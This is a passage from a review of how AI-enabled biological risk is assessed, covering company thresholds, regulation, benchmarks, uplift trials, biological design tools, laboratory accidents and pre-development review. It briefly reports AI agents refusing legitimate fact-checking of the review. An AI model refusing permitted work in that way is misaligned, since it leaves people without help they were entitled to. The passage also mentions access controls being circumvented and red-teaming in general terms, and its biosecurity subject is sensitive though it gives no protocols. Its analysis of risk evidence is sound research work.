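The right-hand column is probably more useful than the ranking. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score three times the median, so closing much of the gap does not require new science. Analysis and evaluation, the part thresholds rely on most, has the lowest ceiling. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

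Stelling and colleagues also found that companies leave themselves discretion over how to respond. Many say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them. Several measure their risk relative to competitors. If two companies can each relax their safeguards because the other has, both can end up with weaker safeguards than either wanted.

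A score of 34% measures how a company's written framework compares with a benchmark, not how much of its biological risk the company controls. What companies do may differ from what they have written, and the reviewers looked more for the presence of commitments than for their quality. The benchmark came from earlier work that SaferAI researchers had helped to write, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose marks. The frameworks also cover dangers other than biological ones, and several have changed since the review.

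One complaint was that some commitments had become weaker without a published explanation. Anthropic now posts a marked-up comparison with each new version of its policy, so readers can see which words have changed, though they may not learn why.

### What the law adds

Laws have started to refer to these frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but perhaps also to commit to less, because a statement that a company "may consider" a pause is almost impossible to violate, unlike a commitment to pause at a measured level.

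The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign it supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission also uses the code as a guide when judging what non-signatories do instead.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that the requirements still leave providers considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk, what they record and what they tell the AI Office. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so officials struggle to compare companies' results. Most testing covers the standard public version of a model. Programmes that loosen restrictions for trusted users receive less consistent attention, although a vetted virologist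 using a model without filters may get much more from it than an ordinary customer. Officials also have limited information about what companies do after a worrying result.

In its nine recommendations, GovAI asks providers to map each capability threshold to a named response and to report uplift in a standard format. Both would help a regulator more than further general promises, because an official could check a statement such as "above this level, access is limited to verified institutions" without first deciding whether the company's overall judgement was reasonable.

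As Pannu and colleagues point out, the Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research, which could include many biological AI tools. RAND's strategy would apply to these models.

### Why there is no common threshold

If every company used the same minimum threshold, none could gain an advantage by choosing a weaker one. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive such thresholds by estimating how much expected harm AI adds:

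ΔE = Σⱼ (Eⱼ with AI − Eⱼ without AI)

where j is one way of causing harm, and each E multiplies the attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. They also scale the AI-enabled harm by how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for vetted users only, and potentially higher for files that anyone can copy and alter. A threshold that considers ability alone would treat all three releases alike.

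The method produced a usable trigger for cybersecurity. Evaluators can test whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, were the first to succeed. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose that reliable completion within a fixed computing budget should trigger stronger safeguards at every company.

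The same two models show why a common rule would help. OpenAI determined that GPT-5.5 had reached its High threshold for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so it didn't require a response.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent indicator for biology. They wanted one that still distinguishes between strong models, has been validated by people outside a single company, and covers the whole chain of steps, but each existing kind of evidence lacks at least one of these qualities.

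| Evidence | Still distinguishes between strong models? | Validated beyond one company? | Covers the whole chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about planning | No, top models score near the maximum | Yes | No |
| Questions about practical laboratory problems | Yes | Yes, for the best-established test | No |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Not a test with a maximum score | No | Mostly |

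These shortcomings make each test a poor basis for a common threshold. Every leading model would cross a threshold based on the planning questions, so regulators could not use it to decide which model to worry about. A model could cross one based on the laboratory questions by improving at a single stage, even if later stages remained as hard as before. Company trials come closest to measuring the real concern, but regulators can't repeat them, and rival companies have no reason to accept a limit that only Anthropic can measure.

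More effort can only partly fix the shortage of evidence, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have almost nothing to check their estimates against, and no responsible laboratory could test all the steps of an attack together. Cybersecurity analysts, by contrast, can check their estimates against records of real break-ins. Better interviews with experts can narrow the disagreement between them without showing that they are right.

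Anterola and colleagues describe what a biological threshold might look like once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each step, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be met if the 90th percentile of the simulated increases in the chance of success exceeded a preset limit, such as a doubling. This is cautious, since the threshold could be met even if nearly 90% of the results fell below the limit. The increase would also have to come from the steps that currently stop people, most of which need materials or hands-on skill. Otherwise, further gains in planning, where models already do well, could meet the threshold without changing the danger much.

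A common threshold would also need an agreed scale of harm. The companies refer to mass casualties, but California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A threshold based on the companies' wording would miss much of what the law covers.

Regulators cannot yet show that any particular threshold separates models that are too dangerous from those that are not. A company can still set a cautious threshold for itself, and regulators could agree on a shared test before they agree on a limit, which would at least make companies' results comparable.

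### Predictable rules and combined tools

Supporters of thresholds mainly value the chance to debate early what should trigger a response. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, beyond voluntary safeguards. Once a model is ready for release, the company has already paid to develop it and its competitors may be weeks behind, so almost any evidence of danger will look open to debate. A rule set the year before is harder to dispute. With the rule in place, developers also know what to prepare, and customers know that access may change.

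Critics can object that a threshold usually applies to one model, while the danger may come from several products together. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, attribute falling barriers to a combination of AI advice, AI design, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. Suppose a rule requires action when a product triples a beginner's chance of completing a project. A chatbot doubles it, and an automated laboratory doubles it again. The beginner's chance has quadrupled, but neither product has reached the threshold, so neither company has to act.

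In 2025 Pannu and colleagues found that none of the small studies in the field had measured how such "stacking" changes the risk. There were already signs that stacking matters for legitimate science. Anterola and colleagues cite the Virtual Lab, a system of AI agents that used several protein tools to design 92 small antibody-like proteins, which researchers then tested in the laboratory. They also cite LabOS, which links AI agents to smart glasses and robots to help people during experiments. Neither example demonstrates a complete harmful project, but both systems reduce the work that the later steps used to require.

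Thresholds can cover some combinations of a model with other tools. OpenAI's upper threshold includes a model that completes the engineering work without human help, which in practice would require other tools and equipment. A company could also test its model with the best available design tools attached, and repeat the test when someone releases a better one. This would detect a rise in risk even if the model itself hadn't changed, which most current rules would not do.

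Deciding who must respond would be harder. If a chatbot becomes dangerous only when users connect it to another group's free program, the chatbot's developer can restrict the connection, but users may switch to a different chatbot, and the other group can't recall its program. A DNA supplier may have the best chance of stopping a harmful project, although it built neither product. A rule for combinations therefore has to give duties to several parties, and probably only a government can do that.

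Thresholds for single models leave a serious gap, as critics say, but abandoning thresholds would not close it. A committee making an overall judgement could consider every combination of products and still take no action. It makes more sense to keep the thresholds as a minimum and have someone review combinations on a fixed schedule, with the power to require safeguards even when no single product has crossed a threshold.

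### How thresholds meet the criteria

| Criterion | Companies' frameworks | Proposal by Pannu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Democratisation | Covered by thresholds for help to novices | Noted, with no separate measure |
| Needed skill | Named in most thresholds | No separate measure |
| Vulnerability | No separate measure | Partly, through abilities that defeat existing defences |
| Governability | Partly, through access and security measures | Partly, through limits on access |
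| Magnitude of consequences | "Catastrophic" or "severe", seldom defined by a number | Pandemic-scale harm first |
| Existing countermeasures | The company's own safeguards | Possible safeguards listed |
| Accidents and misuse | Mainly misuse | Both |
| Interaction | Partly, in OpenAI's upper threshold | Identified as an untested problem |
| Stated baseline | The tools of 2021 for OpenAI, less exact for others | Existing technology, such as search engines |
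| Revision | Frequent new versions | Regular updates to thresholds |
| Stated uncertainty | Precaution when evidence is unclear | No separate measure |
| Benefits | Considered when companies adjust safeguards | A reason to target only the worst harms |
| Link to decisions | Strong in principle, weakened by discretion | Responses set before testing |
| Comparable results | Poor, because wording and tests differ | Standard tests recommended |

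Thresholds are tied more closely to decisions than ratings, matrices or probability models are, because they reduce a complicated risk to a yes or a no. This loses information, since a model just under the threshold gets the same answer as one far below it. A company could do better with several levels, each with a somewhat stricter response than the one below.

Capability thresholds cover accidents weakly. A company that checks only whether its model helps someone make a weapon will miss the risk that the model's wrong advice could injure a student with no harmful intent. Thresholds for accidents would need different evidence, such as how often a model leaves out a safety step.

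In both cases, the rule can work only as well as the test that triggers it. A company that promises to act when its model doubles a beginner's success needs a test that can detect that doubling.

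## What tests of AI models tell an assessor

Few published tests could reliably detect the effect if AI doubled beginners' odds of success. The largest laboratory trial so far had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Other tests are quicker or give clearer results, but they measure something further from real harm, such as how many questions a model answers correctly. An assessor therefore needs to know which part of a framework each kind of evidence can inform.

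| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Criteria it informs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | What a model answers correctly on its own | Needed skill (knowledge only) | Whether a person could get the answers and use them |
| Agent benchmark | What a model completes on a computer with other tools | Needed skill, interaction | Whether the physical work would succeed |
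| Expert red-teaming | The worst output that skilled testers can obtain | Vulnerability, existing countermeasures | How often other users would obtain it |
| Planning trial | The quality of people's plans with and without a model | Stated baseline, needed skill | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trial | What people achieve by hand with and without a model | Stated baseline, needed skill | Other people, newer models, access to materials |
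| Literature review | What published experiments show about a biological AI tool | Needed skill, magnitude of consequences | Unpublished work and new combinations |

None of these tests measures intent, so an assessor has to look at real use to judge it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible misuse in September 2026. The company took them as evidence that researchers linked to certain states get around its access controls, but did not think they showed an imminent threat. The count includes only the cases the company detected.

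Surveys are weaker evidence. The same article describes one in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines experts who see an increased risk now with those who only expect one.

### What benchmark scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that developers can easily rerun on every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best known in this field, covers practical laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on this test, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

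That gap can overstate the difference in knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who used this test among others in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague. The format also magnifies differences, because an answer counts only if the test-taker marks every statement in a set correctly. On sets of five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time gets about 24% of the questions right (0.75⁵), while someone who does so 85% of the time gets about 44%.

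Benchmarks also become less informative over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. They found that many tasks no longer provide information about new models. Recent gains are concentrated in a harder group of tasks that are still informative and that theory links to real-world risk. A small rise in the overall score can therefore hide a large rise on these harder tasks.

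According to *BioTIER* (2026), many benchmarks are small or narrow, and most do not separate knowledge with catastrophic potential from ordinary dual-use or benign knowledge. A model could therefore get a higher score on such a test by learning only harmless biology.

Newer benchmarks test agents on longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends matching tasks to the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the results can be used in a risk chain, and having software rather than people grade the finished work. Chan and colleagues report that every agent tested on the benchmark beat the median expert. In three laboratory checks, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA as intended. These results are better evidence than exam scores because the agents had to produce something that worked.

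Agents do much worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, but withheld what the laboratory had decided. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. The same model may therefore help experts more than beginners, who probably could not supply that hint. The scores are rough because they come from one run per task, and the grading treats the laboratory's decision as the right answer even if another choice would have been as good.

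OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks because older benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while daily laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images.

Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews what these evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Suppose a model's score rises from 60% to 90%, beginners think to ask the right question half the time, and they can carry out a correct answer in the lab one time in ten. The 30-point gain then raises their success rate at that step from 3% to 4.5%. The assessor still has to consider whether these people could get the materials and whether any of them would want to do harm.

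A low score can also mean that the model refused to answer. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero on one of their benchmarks. Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in the review and got refusals from nearly every model, though the work was legitimate. An assessor needs one result with the safeguards off, to find out what the model can do, and another with them on, to find out what customers can get from it.

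### Trials of written plans

Expert red-teaming can show that a model can produce dangerous output, but it has no comparison group. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that red-teaming therefore can't establish whether a model helps people in general more than public sources do. To establish that, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

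In a 2023 RAND test, 15 teams played attackers. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts then judged how workable the teams' plans were, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time. It is not the probability that the models had no effect. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

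OpenAI's 2024 trial, the source of Walsh's accuracy scores, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Participants who used GPT-4 and the internet scored higher on accuracy than those who used the internet alone, by an average of 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain is also hard to interpret because OpenAI gave them a research version of the model that refused fewer requests.

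Both studies are now dated, since they tested models from 2023. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial on an unreleased model. It had 527 participants with little training, about 140 of them in the biological part. Some participants used the model from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Expert graders assessed the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

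The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The biology results did not meet this standard, although graders rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as equal to an expert's or better.

A rule that requires two positive results reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. If each comparison had a 60% chance of detecting a real gain and the two were independent, both would detect it only 36% of the time. "No material uplift" is therefore a weaker finding than "no uplift", and an assessor should copy the first phrase into the framework.

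*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A model that confidently gives wrong advice can leave people worse off.

### Beginners at a computer and at the bench

Two trials published in February 2026 used similar AI models from mid-2025 but had very different results. Participants solved problems on a computer in one trial and worked with their hands in the other.

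Zhang and colleagues ran the first. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison.

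An assessor cannot tell from the ratio how good the beginners became, because a rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% both give about 4.16. The sample was also small. Ten people without science degrees did all the written tasks, sometimes with a model and sometimes without, and 47 others typically did one programming task each. Perhaps most surprisingly, models working alone often did better than beginners using them. The beginners sometimes discarded good answers or failed to ask for them, so their scores understate what more practised users could get.

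Until 2025, trials of hands-on work were tiny or short. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one in which AI guided non-experts in engineering bacteria to produce insulin, and it was useful mainly as practice in running such studies. The first large trial followed in summer 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in the field.

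*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The participants had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work through five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

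| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and it warrants some caution. Frustration with the tools may affect whether people keep attending, so the regular attenders in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

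When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a slight hindrance, no effect or a doubling, but make a tripling unlikely. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers planned the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so its result should carry less weight than the main outcome and is better treated as something to test in the next trial.

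Completion rates were lower than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and a panel of specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial lost most of its statistical power. But the cell-culture task was easier than expected. More than half of the beginners completed it without AI or a teacher, although specialists had assumed that it required skills learned from a mentor.

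The participants' own opinions would have been misleading about how much AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial also left out some things that would make a real project harder, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But it may have understated how much AI could help, because 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

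### Why the beginners failed

A common interpretation of the laboratory trial was that models can supply knowledge but not hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this interpretation by examining the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer.

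In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at 41% (12 of 29).

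If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the 29 who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, bad advice caused a good part of the failure, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes responsible. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. The transcripts can't show how many more beginners would finish with these models, because those who get past the first obstacle may meet others.

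RAND and SecureBio produced the reanalysis, and SecureBio researchers have taken a side in the wider debate. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people's inexperience to keep them from doing harm. The cell-culture result gives this argument some support. However, the main outcome was that about 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core tasks despite a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time, which gives some support to the opposing view.

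Another objection is that researchers should have tested experts rather than novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will arrive sooner, because experts have less to learn. There is less evidence about experts. Anthropic has reported trials in which biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with its models than with the internet alone, although even their best plans had serious flaws. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a model that proposed changes to a standard, harmless procedure and made it 79 times as efficient. Human scientists set up and ran the experiments, and no group of experts tried to improve the same procedure without AI, so the result shows what the model can do but does not measure uplift.

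Surveys of working scientists suggest that AI has a smaller effect in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it with lab work. For now, an assessor can reasonably rate AI's help with knowledge and planning as high and its help with physical work as lower, though the second rating is much less certain.

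### What biological AI tools can do

Trials with volunteers suit chatbots, but most of the evidence on biological AI tools comes from published experiments. In 2025 the National Academies committee concluded that the available tools could design simpler structures such as proteins, but none could design a new virus from scratch. It also found that the data needed to train such a tool did not exist.

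A later experiment has made that conclusion partly out of date. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA sequences, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Bettelheim and Owens describe the result as the first use of this technology to create an organism not seen in nature.

eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, disagrees. The essay compares the work to training a language model further on thousands of poems, including many copies of a single one, giving it that poem's opening line and then praising it for writing poetry. Chan and colleagues also cite a follow-up study in which the working designs stayed close to known sequences. They add that no published study has taken an AI design for a new human pathogen all the way to laboratory confirmation.

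The committee's statement about viruses in general therefore needs a qualification, but as far as published work shows, its conclusion still holds for viruses that infect people. An assessor could record a change in one obstacle (writing a complete, working genome) and keep the existing rating for human pathogens until there is evidence about them.

Test results for an openly released model also go out of date quickly, because others can train it further. Results from release day are therefore only a lower bound on what the model will be able to do. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later trained the released model further and recovered a modest ability in that area.

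### Whether to review the literature or test the tools

Specialists disagree about how to assess these tools. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues present the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's case for relying mainly on published literature and expert interviews. Biological tools differ so much that a test for one is often useless for another. A test of protein design, for example, is no use for assessing a program that assembles genomes.

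It is also hard to know which tools to test. Governments can identify leading chatbots by their developer or by the computing power used in training, but universities and companies of all sizes build biological tools, often with little computing power. Training AlphaFold2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Testing can itself be hazardous if it requires someone to work out how to do a dangerous task.

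*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that confidently answering whether AI increases biorisk requires a sound theory of how harm would happen and a robust way to test it. Without that test, the theory is speculation. Ten experts who have read the same five papers may agree and still be wrong, and someone reviewing the literature would count their agreement as evidence.

Assessors can save time by reviewing the literature before testing tools. Suppose a review takes two working days per tool and a proper test takes 60. Reviewing 1,000 tools would take 2,000 days, and testing them all would take 60,000. If the review picked out 50 tools for testing, the total would be 5,000 days. The Global Risk Index used this kind of review to compare 57 tools and, according to Chan and colleagues, found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. Testing all 57 directly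 would have required many different experiments.

Reading about an experiment is not always enough to rate an AI tool. Two accounts of an experiment on viruses that infect bacteria disagree about whether the model invented something or nearly copied it, and an assessor who had read only one could have rated the tool correctly only by luck. Researchers could help settle the question, without creating any danger, by removing the closest known relatives of a harmless virus from the training data and checking whether the model still produces a working design.

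The two positions are closer than they appear. Smith and colleagues would add direct tests where a review identifies a high-risk group of tools and the literature is inconclusive. Experts would probe those tools first, and their findings would guide the design of automated tests for later models. Smith and colleagues also wrote that testing is difficult because the tools take considerable technical skill to use. That reason is now weaker because AI agents can operate some of the tools, which makes testing easier and the results more urgent.

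### How far one result should move a rating

The laboratory trial can show how much a single result is worth. Suppose that beforehand an assessor thought it equally likely that the models of mid-2025 doubled beginners' odds of completing the core tasks or made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. If the doubling was real, a null result would still occur 64% of the time. If there was no effect, it would occur about 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

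P(doubling, given a null result) = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.40

The assessor's belief in a doubling should fall from 50% to 40%, a small change for a trial of this size. The trial had a better chance, 73%, of detecting a tripling, so the same calculation would reduce a 50% belief in a tripling to about 22%.

"Not significant" is a crude summary, however. An assessor who uses the counts, 4 of 77 in the AI group against 5 of 76 in the other, should lower the probability of a doubling further, to about 30%, because the AI group did slightly worse. The AI group's better results on individual steps are evidence in the other direction. A moderate reduction is therefore reasonable, and experts seem to have made one. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the trial's co-authors, reports that several people revised their estimates of current risk "somewhat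 downwards".

The size of the change should also depend on which users and models the rating covers. The trial is direct evidence about beginners using models from mid-2025, weaker evidence about graduate students, and weaker still about experts or models connected to laboratory robots.

Results also go out of date. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and its findings appeared six months after it ended. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick benchmarks that companies run on each model are still predictive. The trial cost $1.9 million, and METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. Testing twice a year suits models that a company can restrict after release, but not models whose files anyone can download.

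Assessors can guard against wishful interpretation by writing down, before a test, how they would respond to each result. For instance, after the panel forecast 12% and 27%, an assessor could have decided to raise the rating for needed skill by one level if the gap was 15 percentage points, and to leave it unchanged until the next trial if the gap was under five.

A null result is most misleading when nobody records the reason for it. The headline figures of 2025 don't show whether beginners failed because the models gave bad advice or because laboratory work takes practice. Bad advice could disappear with the next model, while the need for practice may last for years. An assessor who enters only "no significant uplift" in the framework will not know which obstacle the rating depends on or when to review it.

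## Accidents, benefits and public concern

Most frameworks for AI and biotechnology concentrate on misuse, and few give much weight to a tool's potential benefits or to how the public would react to it. Beginners' failures in the laboratory offer some reassurance about misuse but not about accidents, because a failed experiment may also infect the person doing it.

### More experiments and more newcomers

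In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), Sudarshan and Hersman argue that policymakers should pay more attention to accidents. They describe laboratory accidents as a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. They expect experiments to become more numerous and more ambitious as AI enables more people to attempt advanced biological work. Some newcomers will be "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mostly mean no harm but work at the margins of the usual safety rules.

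Some evidence suggests that AI helps less experienced people do biotechnology work. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who completed gene-editing experiments with CRISPR-GPT. This doesn't show that AI has already caused more accidents, and Sudarshan and Hersman write only that it may raise the total risk. They also consider most accidents less serious than misuse, which is rarer.

Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that AI-enabled biology still takes a huge amount of manual laboratory work, which is a barrier to anyone planning a weapon. But this work also creates a risk of accidents, because a well-meaning beginner could spill something.

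Automation removes some chances for accidents but may leave the user less able to deal with a failure. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed, but the person requesting an experiment doesn't need their expertise. If such a laboratory ran without those people, a user might not recognise a dangerous fault. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, so they provide little evidence about accidents with living organisms.

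### What an assessor of accidents needs to count

The number of accidents depends on who does the experiments as well as how many there are. In this hypothetical example, AI doubles the number of experiments done by established laboratories and increases the number done by newcomers tenfold, while each group's accident rate stays the same.

| | Accident rate | Experiments before AI | Accidents before AI | Experiments with AI | Accidents with AI |
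|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratories | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 20 |
| Newcomers | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **101,000** | **11** | **210,000** | **30** |

The number of experiments roughly doubles, but the number of accidents nearly triples because newcomers do a larger share of the work. AI could also make people safer. If its advice halved the newcomers' accident rate, the total would be 25 accidents. An assessor therefore needs the number of experiments in each group and the accident rate with and without AI.

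The assessor also has to estimate how bad an accident could become. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) contrasts contamination that closes a laboratory temporarily with an infectious release that keeps spreading. The conditions that let an incident grow need to be assessed separately from its cause. A laboratory might have very few spills but take a week to notice one, and its accident rate alone would make it look safe.

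Sudarshan and Hersman propose a central registry of incidents and near misses that covers AI-assisted work. The registry would help, but assessors could easily misread its first results. Suppose laboratories have 100 accidents a year and report 20% of them. If the registry raises the reporting rate to 60% and better training cuts accidents to 80, reports rise from 20 to 48 even though the laboratories have become safer.

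Sudarshan and Hersman also prioritize biosafety certificates for users of high-risk AI models, safety checks by insurers, funders and investors, and containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including when an experiment must stop for review. Certificates would not cover a hobbyist who has downloaded a model, and hobbyists are among the people the two worry about most.

Some biosafety measures also make misuse harder, since a laboratory that tracks its dangerous samples is more likely to notice a theft. But an assessor should not treat safeguards against accidents as proof of safeguards against misuse, or the reverse. A laboratory with no robot injuries may still have no policy on which requests to refuse. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a physical interlock, which can stop a machine but not the release of harmful information.

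### A review before anyone builds the model

Benefits are hard to add to an assessment once the developer has finished the model and wants to release it. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues propose weighing risks against benefits before development begins. They think this is feasible because developers build many biological AI models for one purpose, which reviewers can judge from the plan. Weighing them this early is harder for a broad foundation model because its abilities may surprise its developers.

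The review has five components:

1. **Trigger.** Either an expected capability of concern or sensitive training data is enough to require a review. The data condition covers levels 1 to 4 of the Biosecurity Data Levels, a scale from 0 to 4 that ranks biological data by how far they could enable misuse.
2. **Risk review.** Reviewers consider how many such capabilities the model may have, how severe and how likely they are, and how many kinds of pathogen they would apply to. They also consider the training data, the planned safeguards, how openly the developers will release the model, and whether it would surpass existing open models.
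3. **Benefit review.** The developers describe a near-term use in public health, how the model would lead to it, and by when. Reviewers compare the gain with existing methods and check whether a less risky approach could achieve something similar.
4. **Integration.** Reviewers combine the risk and benefit scores into a composite, together with important points that the scores don't capture.
5. **Mitigation.** Reviewers recommend safeguards in proportion to the risk. As a last resort, they can recommend that nobody build the model.

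The data trigger needs less judgement than the capability trigger, because developers know what data they plan to use but can only predict what the model will be able to do. If only the developers hold a sensitive dataset, the risk score should rise, because nobody else could easily have built the same model and it therefore adds more to the baseline risk.

Hanke and colleagues leave it to expert groups to set the scoring formula and the limit above which a project must stop. They expect only a small fraction of models to need a review. The review would be voluntary at first and could become mandatory if it proved useful. In the United States, it would cover computational work that the July 2026 federal policy mostly exempts.

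### A vaccine model under review

Suppose a university team wants to build a model that predicts which vaccine proteins will stay stable without refrigeration. The team would train it mostly on harmless public data, but also on a small private dataset that falls into level 2. The team plans to let anyone download the model.

The model's private training data trigger a review, even though its purpose is not a capability of concern. The reviewers think the model is unlikely to be dangerous as planned. They are more worried that someone could download it and train it further for a harmful purpose, building on what it has already learned from the private data.

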